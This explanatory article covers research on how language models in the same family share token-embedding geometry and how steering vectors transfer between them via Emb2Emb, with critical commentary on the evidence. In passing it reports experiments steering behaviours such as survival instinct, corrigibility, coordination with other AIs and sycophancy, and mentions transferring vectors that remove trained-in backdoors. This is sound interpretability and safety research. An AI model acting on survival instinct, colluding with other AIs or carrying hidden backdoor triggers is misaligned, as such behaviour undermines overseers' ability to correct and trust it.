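# Shared embedding geometry across language models and the transfer of steering vectors

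## Token embeddings, unembeddings and steering vectors

A language model learns a list of numbers, called a token embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that models of different sizes from the same developer usually arrange their token embeddings in similar ways. They also reported that a steering vector, which changes the behaviour of one such model, often has a similar effect on another once it is linearly transformed. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg presented a first version at Re-Align, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. The full paper, which added Melanie Weber as an author, appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) the same year.

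The result matters in practice because researchers use steering vectors to study and control models. It is also relevant to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

### From token to prediction

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a list of tokens that developers fix before they train the model. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that frequent words take fewer tokens than rare ones. Lee and colleagues studied three model families: GPT2, with about 50,000 tokens, Llama3, with 128,000, and Gemma2, with 256,000. Models in a family differ in size but share one tokenizer, so they all have vectors for the same tokens.

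All of these models are transformers. A transformer has an embedding matrix E, a table with one row per token and d columns, where d is the width of the model. The row for a token becomes h(0), the first hidden state at that token's position. Each layer then computes an update and adds it on:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(h(i))

Here F is everything the layer computes, including the attention step that brings in information from other positions, and each layer has its own F. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the hidden state as a running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. They point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

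After the last layer the model scores every token as a candidate for the next one. It does this with the unembedding matrix U, which also holds one vector of width d per token:

score of token t = ⟨h(last), U[t]⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding coordinates. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Like the standard account in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), these equations omit position information and layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state. The omission is mostly harmless because one can fold the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, apart from a varying scale factor.

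### Tied and untied weights

E and U have the same shape, so a model can use one matrix for both (tied weights) or learn two separate matrices (untied weights). Press and Wolf proposed tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), where it improved prediction in the recurrent networks of the time. Tying also saves parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that the two matrices make up over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small untied model, and about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters.

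Tying saves proportionally fewer parameters in larger models, so practice now differs by scale. The Qwen3 models tie their embeddings and unembeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among those that do not. In the Llama3 family studied by Lee and colleagues, the 1B and 3B models tie, while the 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B models do not. The larger models therefore have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and a match in one does not imply a match in the other.

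### Why two models' vectors need a translation

The vectors for "police" in two models usually can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, because they differ in width. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives widths of 4,096 coordinates for the 8B model, 8,192 for the 70B and 16,384 for the 405B.

Equal widths would not help much either, since the axes are arbitrary. Rotating all the hidden states of a transformer, and every matrix that interacts with them to match, changes the numbers inside but not the model's behaviour. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation throughout a small transformer with a simplified normalisation step, and the prediction error hardly changed. They also found that in ordinarily trained models a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which they tentatively attribute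 to the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. But this gives no reason for coordinate 7 in one model to correspond to coordinate 7 in another. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) compare the situation to two cartographers who map the same country without a compass and produce maps that are both correct but rotated relative to each other.

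What survives the turn is the angle between vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the two lengths:

cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Suppose a two-dimensional model has "cat" at (3, 4) and "dog" at (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second model has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with "cat" at (−4, 3) and "dog" at (−3, 4), so their similarity is still 0.96. But the similarity between the first model's "cat" and the second model's "cat" is 0.

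Researchers therefore compare the angles between tokens within each model, rather than raw coordinates, or check whether a token has the same nearest neighbours in both models. They can also fit a map from one space to the other. A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix; it can stretch and shear, and can connect spaces of different widths. A rotation, used here to include mirror images, is a linear map that preserves all lengths and angles; the mathematical term is "orthogonal". Given pairs of vectors x and y that should correspond, the best linear map W is the one that minimises the sum of the squared distances |Wx − y|². Requiring W to be a rotation gives the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which can be solved exactly with a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition. A rotation requires spaces of equal width, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*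 (2026) notes, so Emb2Emb, Lee and colleagues' method for moving steering vectors between models of different sizes, uses an unrestricted linear map.

Lopardo and colleagues compared two separately trained versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied embeddings and one with untied embeddings. They measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the same token, first with no map, then after the best rotation and after the best linear map.

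| Matrices compared (OLMo-1B) | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied unembedding and tied matrix | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied embedding and tied matrix | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Untied embedding and untied unembedding | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |

Without a map, the matrices look unrelated. A rotation alone recovers most of the agreement in the top row, and the linear map adds more, as expected from its greater freedom to fit. The table also shows that a tied matrix resembles an unembedding much more than an embedding. The same ordering holds between GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, though the gap is smaller (0.507 against 0.376 after rotation). Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to training, where the unembedding is right next to the prediction error and receives stronger corrections early on. After 20,000 steps of the untied OLMo run, the embeddings had moved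 far less from their random starting values than the unembeddings had, with average similarities to those values of 0.87 and about 0.56 respectively. When the team strengthened the corrections that reach a tied matrix through its input role, the bias toward the unembedding shrank, which is good evidence that the imbalance in corrections causes it.

Untied models that make similar predictions need not have matching angles between tokens. One can double the first coordinate of every hidden state, including the embeddings, adjust the layers to suit, and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding. Ignoring normalisation, every score stays the same, but the angles between tokens change in both matrices. A tied model uses the same table for embeddings and unembeddings, so it allows only rotations, which preserve angles. If two untied models have matching angles, the cause must be how training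 shaped them.

### Steering vectors

Since each layer merely adds to the hidden state, an experimenter can add something too. A steering vector v is a vector of width d that goes into the sum at a chosen layer while the model runs, with a multiplier α for its strength:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(h(i)) + αv

Steering vectors change a model's output without changing its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made these vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted one from the other. In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

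A single pair gives a noisy vector, and the approach did not work consistently across behaviours. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the pair with a dataset. (Later papers, Lee and colleagues' among them, cite this work as Rimsky et al.) Their contrastive activation addition starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question, for instance, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The experimenters write out each question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They record the hidden state at that letter in both versions and subtract. The steering vector for a layer is the mean of these differences over the dataset D:

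v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Here a is the hidden state at the chosen layer, p is the question, and c₊ and c₋ are the two answer letters. The two versions differ only in the last letter, so subtracting their hidden states cancels most of the information about the question's topic and wording. The difference between "A" and "B" as letters remains within each pair, but it averages out across pairs if the answer showing the behaviour is labelled "A" about as often as "B".

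Panickssery and colleagues added steering vectors at every position after the user's prompt to steer seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or change), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 with −1. The corresponding figures for hallucination were 0.54, 0.78 and 0.42. Sycophancy hardly responded on this test, with figures of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so a steering vector can fail to push in the intended direction even in the model it comes from. The effect also depends on the layer (the best were around layer 13 in the 7B model and 14 or 15 in the 13B), and large multipliers degrade the text.

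A vector made this way is specific to one layer of one model. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which covers Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, uses a new set of vectors for each size. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single GPU to make a vector. Reusing one therefore saves little time, and much of the interest in a successful transfer lies in what it would reveal about the two models.

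### Earlier work on aligning word vectors

The idea of fitting a map between two separately learned sets of word vectors is more than a decade old. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) found that the English and Spanish vectors for numbers and animals formed similar shapes. They fitted a linear map on 5,000 frequent words and their translations, then tested it on the next 1,000. The nearest Spanish vector was the right translation for 33% of English words, and for 53% with much more training text. The map could join spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and worked best from 800 in English to 200 in Spanish. In *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) scaled all vectors to length 1 and allowed only rotations. Accuracy rose from 30% to 39% with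 300 dimensions on each side, but they made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Smith and colleagues argued for allowing only rotations because mapping a word into the other language and back should recover the original vector, and if the return map is the transpose of the first, the first must be a rotation. They also showed that the restriction helps with poor data. With a makeshift dictionary of strings spelled alike in English and Italian, an unrestricted linear map translated 1% of words correctly, compared with 40% for their rotation-based method.

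Lee and colleagues applied this approach to the token embeddings of contemporary large language models, comparing them with one another. Earlier studies had mostly aligned word vectors across languages, across embedding techniques such as word2vec and GloVe, or across text and images. Pairing the vectors is easier here than in translation because the models share a tokenizer, so each token is matched with itself and no pair is wrong. Their use of the map was also new. Mikolov's map was applied to words, whereas Lee and colleagues fitted theirs on tokens and then applied it to steering vectors, which come from hidden states in the middle layers and were not used in the fit.

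## Global and local similarity between models' embeddings

### Angles across the whole vocabulary

To compare the global geometry of two models, Lee and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens at random and, for each model, made a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of tokens, about 200 million in total. The tables are the same size even if the models' embeddings have different dimensions, so they can be compared without mapping one space to the other. Lee and colleagues then computed the Pearson correlation between the two tables. It is 1 if the cosines in one model are an increasing linear function of those in the other, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. If every cosine in one model is 0.2 higher than in the other, the correlation is still 1.

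Correlations between the four GPT2 models ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, with the highest between the two largest models. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one table that the other predicts, which here is about 48% to 79%. The unembeddings of Llama3 scored 0.75 between the 1B and 70B models, 0.94 between 1B and 3B, and 0.99 between 8B and 11B-Vision. Gemma2's scores were less uniform, at 0.70 between the 2B and 9B models but only 0.39 between 2B and 27B and 0.36 between 9B and 27B.

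Lee and colleagues also included the instruction-tuned versions of the Llama3 models, which Meta trained further to follow requests. Each correlated at 0.98 or more with its base model, so the extra training hardly changed the angles between embeddings.

### Tied and untied models

Lee and colleagues compared the single matrix of the tied Llama3 1B model with the separate embedding and unembedding matrices of the untied 8B model. The 1B matrix correlated at 0.87 with the unembeddings and at 0.01 with the embeddings. For the tied 3B model, the correlations were 0.88 and −0.01. The correlation between the untied 8B and 70B models was also much higher for their unembeddings (0.86) than for their embeddings (0.41).

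Lee and colleagues conclude that models in the same family are similar at the output, and that tying the weights makes their input embeddings similar too. They argue from the formula for a token's score, ⟨h(last), U[t]⟩. If two models of equal width have the same unembeddings up to a rotation and give every token the same score, their final hidden states must match up to the same rotation, because the unembeddings span the hidden space. Untied models would therefore start from different embeddings but end with similar hidden states. This is an inference, since they compared the unembeddings and not the hidden states. They add that the similar embeddings of tied models "may merely be an artifact" of the tying.

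Lopardo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Qwen3 with a different measure, the share of a token's ten nearest neighbours that two matrices have in common. The tied 4B model's matrix shared 71% of neighbours with the untied 8B model's unembeddings and 37% with its embeddings. The 8B model's own unembeddings also shared 37% with its embeddings. The tied OLMo-1B's matrix shared 73% with the untied version's unembeddings and 50% with its embeddings.

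Some of the weak agreement between untied embeddings could also arise because they tend to stay close to their random starting values, which are unlikely to match between two models. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average similarity to those values of 0.75 in OLMo-7B after 50,000 steps and 0.32 in Pythia-1B at the end of training. For Llama3, this explanation is only a guess.

### Rebuilding a token from its neighbours

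Most of the 200 million pairs in the global test consist of unrelated tokens. A high correlation therefore leaves open whether two models agree on which tokens are closest to "police". To study this local geometry, Lee and colleagues used Locally Linear Embeddings (LLE), a method that Roweis and Saul published in 2000. It approximates each token vector e(i) as a weighted sum of its k nearest neighbours, here with k = 10. The weights w(i, j) are those that minimise

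|e(i) − Σ w(i, j) e(j)|²

where the sum runs over the neighbours j and the weights must add up to 1. All other tokens get a weight of 0.

The weights stay the same if one rotates, rescales or shifts the whole space. Because they add up to 1, the error equals |Σ w(i, j) (e(j) − e(i))|², which contains only differences between vectors, and a shift cancels out of those. A rotation leaves the length of the error unchanged. Rescaling multiplies every possible error by the same factor, so the smallest one occurs at the same weights. The problem also has an exact solution:

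w(i) = C⁻¹1 / (1ᵀC⁻¹1)

Here C is the 10 × 10 matrix of inner products between the differences e(j) − e(i), and the "1" beside it is a column of ones. Lee and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of C to make it invertible.

If a two-dimensional model places a token at (1, 0) and its two neighbours at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the token is exactly the weighted average of those neighbours, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second model places the token at (10, 2) and its neighbours at (10, 0) and (10, 8), which is the first arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, doubled in size and shifted 10 to the right. The same weights give the token's position in the second model.

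For each token, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its weights in the two models. A token scores high only if the models share most of its heavily weighted neighbours and weight them similarly. Most tokens scored high in the Llama3 unembeddings. Lee and colleagues report the same trend for GPT2, Gemma2 and the Llama3 embeddings, but they present the results as histograms without averages, so it is hard to say how much the families differ.

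Every comparison also had a group of tokens that scored 0 because their two sets of ten neighbours had no member in common. Lee and colleagues suspected that these tokens were undertrained. Undertrained tokens, such as the well-known "SolidGoldMagikarp", are in the tokenizer's list but hardly ever occur in the training text. Their vectors would stay close to their random starting values, so chance would determine their neighbours.

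They checked this against lists of undertrained tokens by Land and Bartolo, and the match was poor. For Llama3-8B, their procedure picked out 13,967 tokens, of which 924 (7%) were among the 2,225 listed. For GPT2-medium, it picked out 3,581, of which 106 (3%) were among the 967 listed. Drawing tokens at random would find undertrained ones about a quarter as often for Llama3 and two thirds as often for GPT2. Most of the zeros therefore need another explanation. Perhaps many tokens have dozens of almost equally close neighbours, so that small differences between models change which ten come first.

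### Intrinsic dimension

Lee and colleagues call the other local measure the intrinsic dimension of a token. They run a principal component analysis on the token's nearest neighbours, which finds the directions along which these points vary, ordered from most variance to least. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions, taken in that order, needed to account for 95% of the variance. If the neighbours lay close to a flat sheet, it would be 2.

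In a sample from GPT2-medium, the token "56" had the lowest value, 508, and its neighbours are other numbers such as "57" and "54". "Police" had 577, with neighbours such as "cops" and "NYPD". The fragment "oit" had the highest, 635, and its neighbours include "mathemat", "yip" and "FontSize". Lee and colleagues used 1,200 neighbours per token for these figures, according to an earlier version of the paper.

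From such values, Lee and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the embeddings "lie on a lower dimensional manifold". A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a sphere. The evidence that the embeddings lie on one is weak. GPT2-medium has 1,024 coordinates, and its tokens got values from 508 to 635. Lee and colleagues got 611 when they ran the same procedure on points drawn at random from a Gaussian cloud, which has no lower-dimensional structure. With 1,200 points in 1,024 dimensions, some directions have little variance purely by chance, so fewer than 1,024 are enough to reach the 95%. The tokens' values should therefore be compared with 611. The value for "56" is 17% lower and the value for "oit" is 4% higher, and seven of the 14 tokens in the table are above 611. Some tokens do have neighbourhoods with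 fewer dimensions than chance would give, but this is far from showing that the whole vocabulary lies on a low-dimensional surface.

Two other papers dispute the idea of a single manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) statistically tests four language models and finds that the local dimension varies from place to place, which rules out a manifold. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) argues for a stratified manifold, made up of pieces with different dimensions.

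Lee and colleagues attach more importance to the relative values, and these do carry information in two of the three families. To test whether tokens with a low intrinsic dimension have neighbours of related meaning, they used ConceptNet, a network of concepts connected by relations. For each token they looked up its 50 nearest neighbours and counted the links d on the shortest path to each one, treating anything beyond five links as five:

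coherence = 1 − average of min(d, 5)/5

If half the neighbours are one link away and the rest are out of reach, the coherence is 0.4. Over 500 tokens, the rank correlation between coherence and intrinsic dimension was −0.67 in GPT2-medium and −0.45 in Llama3-3B, so more coherent neighbourhoods tended to have fewer dimensions in these two models. In Gemma2-2B it was +0.22, the opposite of the expected result. The paper's suggested explanation is that ConceptNet may suit Gemma2 badly, because the model's vocabulary contains many special tokens, emojis and non-English words. These figures use 100 neighbours to compute the intrinsic dimension. With 1,000, the correlations weakened to −0.56, −0.18 and +0.02 respectively, so the result for Llama3 depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood.

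Finally, Lee and colleagues compared the intrinsic dimensions of 500 tokens across models. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.96 in GPT2, but as low as −0.09 in Gemma2. The table shows some of these correlations alongside the global correlations for the same models.

| Models and matrix | Global correlation | Correlation of intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 small and XL | 0.69 | 0.77 |
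| GPT2 large and XL | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Llama3 1B and 8B, unembeddings | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama3 1B and 8B, embeddings | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Llama3 8B and 70B, unembeddings | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Llama3 8B and 70B, embeddings | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Gemma2 2B and 9B | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Gemma2 2B and 27B | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemma2 9B and 27B | 0.36 | −0.03 |

Lee and colleagues describe most of the local results as consistent with the global ones. That is true of GPT2 and Gemma2, but the untied Llama3 models reverse the pattern. The 1B and 8B models have almost unrelated angles at the input, yet their intrinsic dimensions agree better there than at the output. Intrinsic dimension is a single number per token and does not record which tokens are neighbours, so two models can agree on it while arranging the vocabulary quite differently. The LLE weights are therefore the more demanding test of local similarity.

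### Training data as an explanation

Lee and colleagues suspect that much of the global similarity comes from the training data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers theoretical support for this. It derives the form W = U√ΣR for a model's word vectors under idealised conditions. U (not the unembedding matrix here) and Σ come from a table of which words follow which contexts in the training text, and R only rotates the result. The inner products between words are UΣUᵀ, which do not depend on R, so two models trained on the same text would have the same angles between their word vectors.

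The theory fits the similarity between unembeddings better than neural collapse, another idea that Lee and colleagues mention. Neural collapse is a tendency of classifiers to spread their class vectors out symmetrically late in training. In its exact form, every pair of vectors has the same cosine, so there would be no variation in cosines for the two tables to share.

In a preliminary comparison, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B, which share a tokenizer but were trained on different datasets, The Pile and Dolma. They call this significantly lower than the correlations within model families, but it is close to the 0.36 and 0.39 between Gemma2-27B and the smaller Gemma2 models.

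They also don't state whether they compared embeddings or unembeddings, which Lopardo and colleagues list as separate matrices in OLMo-7B. If the 0.32 is for unembeddings, it is far below the 0.75 to 0.99 of the Llama3 family, and different training data could well be the reason. If it is for embeddings, the natural comparison is the 0.41 between Llama3-8B and 70B, which is only slightly higher. The two models also differ in size and developer, so even a clear drop couldn't be attributed to the data alone.

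### Shared ancestry within families

Models in a family can also be similar because the developer made one from another. Meta's announcement *Llama 3.2* (2024) reports that the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network. Meta then trained them further with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's output scores. The larger models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

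Meta built 11B-Vision by adding image components to an existing text model and leaving the language-model weights unchanged. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the vision models as functionally the same as the Llama 3.1 text models when the input is only text. Comparing the 8B and 11B-Vision unembeddings, which correlated at 0.99, is therefore close to comparing a model with itself. The embeddings correlated at 0.94, lower than expected for an exact copy. Lee and colleagues may have used the original Llama 3 8B rather than the 3.1 release on which Meta built the vision model.

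The models' weights also confirm the pruning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for whether two models started from independent random values. In each layer of a Llama model, two matrices feed the same set of hidden units. The test matches the units of one model with those of the other twice, once using the activations from each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. For unrelated models the result is spread between 0 and 1, like a p-value. For the first such block of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B it was about 10⁻⁷⁰. Zhu and colleagues also identified which layers of the 8B model Meta had probably used for the 3B.

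Training two models on the same data is not enough to produce a positive test result. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data, starting from different random values, and the test results ranged from 0.03 to 0.81.

Pruning could explain part of the high scores among the smaller Llama3 models, though this is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues did not test the Llama embedding matrices. Pruning could also have affected the comparison of tied and untied models. The 1B model uses one matrix for both embeddings and unembeddings, while its parent has two, and Meta doesn't say how it initialized the shared matrix. If Meta started from the parent's unembeddings, the correlations of 0.87 and 0.01 could partly reflect that choice rather than the two models learning the same geometry independently.

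Gemma2 has a similar complication. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind trained the 27B model from scratch but distilled the 2B and 9B models from a larger teacher. The distilled models learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to all tokens, rather than just the actual next token. They are also the pair with the high correlation (0.70), and both differ from the 27B.

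Distillation is an obvious candidate for the cause, but *Gemma 2* mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests a teacher of the same size as the 27B model. If the teacher was the released 27B itself, distillation would have to have made the two students similar to each other but not to their teacher. In Llama3, too, the 70B model correlates less with its students (0.75 and 0.77) than with the 8B (0.86), though the students are also much smaller.

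The best evidence that similar geometry can arise without shared weights comes from models that are not reported to share any. The unembeddings of Llama3-8B and 70B have a correlation of 0.86. As far as is known, OpenAI trained the four sizes of GPT2 separately on the same text, and they still correlate at 0.69 or more. Lopardo and colleagues compared two OLMo-1B models trained independently on different versions of Dolma, and the tied matrix of one shared 73% of its nearest neighbours with the unembeddings of the other. Similar training data seem enough to produce much of the similarity, at least on the output side.

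## Carrying a steering vector from one model to another

If two models arrange their unembeddings in nearly the same way, a single matrix can map one arrangement onto the other. Emb2Emb fits such a matrix on the unembeddings and then applies it to a steering vector.

### The procedure

Lee and colleagues start from a source model, which supplies the steering vector v, and a target model with the same tokenizer. They draw 100,000 tokens at random and look up the unembedding of each one in both models. (GPT2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so there the sample can't be larger than the whole vocabulary.) They then find the matrix A that minimises

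Σ |A S[t] − T[t]|²

where the sum runs over the sampled tokens, and S[t] and T[t] are the unembeddings of token t in the source and the target. A takes a vector of the source's width and returns one of the target's width. To steer the target, they add the mapped vector at a chosen layer:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(h(i)) + αAv

Fitting A requires only the two unembedding matrices. The experimenter doesn't have to run the target model or collect examples of the behaviour from it, but still has to choose the layer and the multiplier α.

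### The intuition behind it

Lee and colleagues explain why this might work. A token's score is the inner product of the last hidden state and the token's unembedding, so adding that unembedding to the last hidden state raises the score. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a vector added in an earlier layer can still be present at the end. A steering vector that points towards the unembeddings of certain tokens should therefore promote those tokens, and applying A turns it towards the unembeddings of the same tokens in the target model.

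As a check, they listed the tokens whose unembeddings lie closest to some of their vectors. They reversed the vector for short-term reward from layer 26 of Llama3-3B, so that it favoured patience, and found "wait", "delay" and "future" nearby. The corresponding vector from the 8B model, mapped into the 3B model, was closest to "two", "Wait", "waiting" and "three", so some of the meaning survived the transfer, along with some noise.

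Neither step is a proof. In the first, adding the unembedding of token i changes the score of every other token j by ⟨U[i], U[j]⟩, so a token with a longer vector in a similar direction can gain more than token i itself. The second step leaves out more because it ignores how the altered hidden state changes the outputs of later layers, which also enter the sum. A vector added at layer 13 of Llama3-8B still passes through about 18 layers.

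If the layers simply passed an addition along, doubling α would double every change in score. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary steering vectors do. But they do show that a vector's effect on the scores depends on more than its inner products with the unembeddings. Murphy and Brostow's finding that maps fitted on unembeddings do worse in early layers also suggests this.

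### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Even without the later layers, A can match every token exactly and still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the source has two dimensions and three tokens, and the steering vector is v = (−1, 1). The table shows the source and two possible three-dimensional targets. The first is a rotated copy of the source, and the second is the same copy with its last axis doubled.

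| Token | Source | Change in score | Rotated target | Change in score | Stretched target | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | −1 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.2 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | −0.2 | (0, 0.8, 1.2) | +1.6 |
| tax | (0, 1) | +1 | (0, 0, 1) | +1 | (0, 0, 2) | +4 |

A fits all three tokens with no error in both cases. In the rotated target, the mapped vector is (0, −1, 1) and changes the scores exactly as v did in the source. In the stretched target, it is (0, −1, 2) and raises the score of "dog" instead of lowering it.

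With an exact fit, the target's unembedding for token t is A S[t], so the change in its score is

⟨A S[t], Av⟩ = ⟨S[t], AᵀAv⟩

The change in the source was ⟨S[t], v⟩. If the source's unembeddings span its whole space, the changes in the two models agree for every token and steering vector only when AᵀA is the identity matrix, so that A preserves all lengths and angles. This happens exactly when the two models have the same Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of unembeddings. In the stretched target, the inner product of "dog" and "tax" is 2.4 instead of 0.6. If every inner product were larger by the same factor, a smaller α would compensate.

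The correlations between cosine tables come close to testing this condition, but they do not detect differences in vector length or a uniform shift in the cosines. In practice models meet the condition to varying degrees, and models of different widths cannot meet it exactly if each one's unembeddings span its space, because the rank of each Gram matrix would then equal its model's width.

The vector (0, −1, 0.5) works in the stretched target, giving the original changes of −1, −0.2 and +1. It can be found by fitting the map in the opposite direction, from target to source, and applying its transpose to v. This works because a steering vector is a change in the hidden state, while an unembedding is a vector whose dot product with the hidden state gives a token's logit. If the hidden states are stretched along an axis, the unembeddings have to shrink along it to keep the logits the same. Emb2Emb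 learns its map from the unembeddings and applies it to a change in the hidden state, which is right only if the map is close to a rotation, apart from an overall scale.

### Tests within Llama3 and GPT2

For Llama3, Lee and colleagues used the seven behaviours and the two-choice questions from Panickssery and colleagues. They shuffled the answer order and measured the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, normalised over the two answers. They steered the 8B model with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, using multipliers from −2 to 2, and with its own vectors for comparison. The table gives the layers involved and the approximate range of probabilities on each plot across all three vectors.

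| Behaviour | Range of probability | 8B's own vector | From 1B | From 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.495–0.525 | layer 10 | 10 to 12 | 9 to 12 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45–0.60 | layer 13 | 15 to 10 | 13 to 14 |
| Hallucination | 0.25–0.55 | layer 13 | 13 to 10 | 12 to 13 |
| Short-term reward | 0.49–0.52 | layer 13 | 14 to 12 | 10 to 14 |
| Survival instinct | 0.40–0.60 | layer 9 | 15 to 10 | 11 to 13 |
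| Sycophancy | 0.51–0.57 | layer 13 | 15 to 15 | 13 to 13 |
| Refusal | 0.35–0.60 | layer 13 | 15 to 10 | 11 to 12 |

In most cases the transferred vectors follow the same trend as the model's own, but the effects are often tiny. For coordination with other AIs and for short-term reward, the plotted results span only about three percentage points, so even a vector that matches the original hardly changes the model's answers. Hallucination is a much better test because its results span about 30 points. When Lee and colleagues steered the 3B model with vectors from the 1B and 8B models, the ranges again varied widely, from about three points for sycophancy to 40 for hallucination.

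The choice of layers varies with the behaviour and the source model. Four of the seven vectors from the 1B model come from layer 15, at the end of its 16 layers, and three of those are added at layer 10 of the 8B model's 32 layers. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they chose these combinations. If they tried many and kept the ones that worked best on the questions used for the plots, the plots make transfer look more reliable than it is.

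Lee and colleagues tested transfer among four sizes of GPT2 using 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. They subtracted a toxicity vector while the model generated its continuations, then scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They tried every pairing of the four sizes as the source of the vector and the target model. Vectors from other sizes mostly reduced toxicity about as much as the target's own vector.

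Neither test has a reported control that uses a random vector of the same length, or a map fitted after shuffling the token pairs. The missing controls matter more for GPT2, because adding any large enough vector can disrupt a model's text, and disrupted text may also score as less toxic. The multiplier was 20 for the three smaller models and 4 for XL. In the Llama3 test, a vector has to raise the behaviour when added and lower it when subtracted, which a random vector would do only about half the time. Agreement across most of seven behaviours and two sources is therefore some evidence of real transfer, though weaker if the choice of layers favoured combinations with the right sign.

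Lee and colleagues also transferred vectors only between models in the same family. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama3 models by pruning the 8B, so the Llama3 results may be partly due to shared weights. The GPT2 results are better evidence on whether transfer depends on shared weights, because the GPT2 sizes are not known to share any, but they have weaker controls. Lee used Emb2Emb again in a 2025 study of self-verification, in which a reasoning model checks its own answers.

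### Maps fitted on hidden states

Emb2Emb pairs the two models' vectors token by token, so it requires a shared tokenizer. The alternative is to run both models on the same texts, record their hidden states at chosen layers, and fit a map between those states. This takes more computation, but it works for any two models and fits the map in the space where the steering vector will act.

Several groups used this approach in 2025. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that remove backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to a hidden trigger. Lee and colleagues cite their paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, as concurrent work. Other researchers moved steering vectors from small models to larger ones with affine maps, which are linear maps plus a fixed offset.

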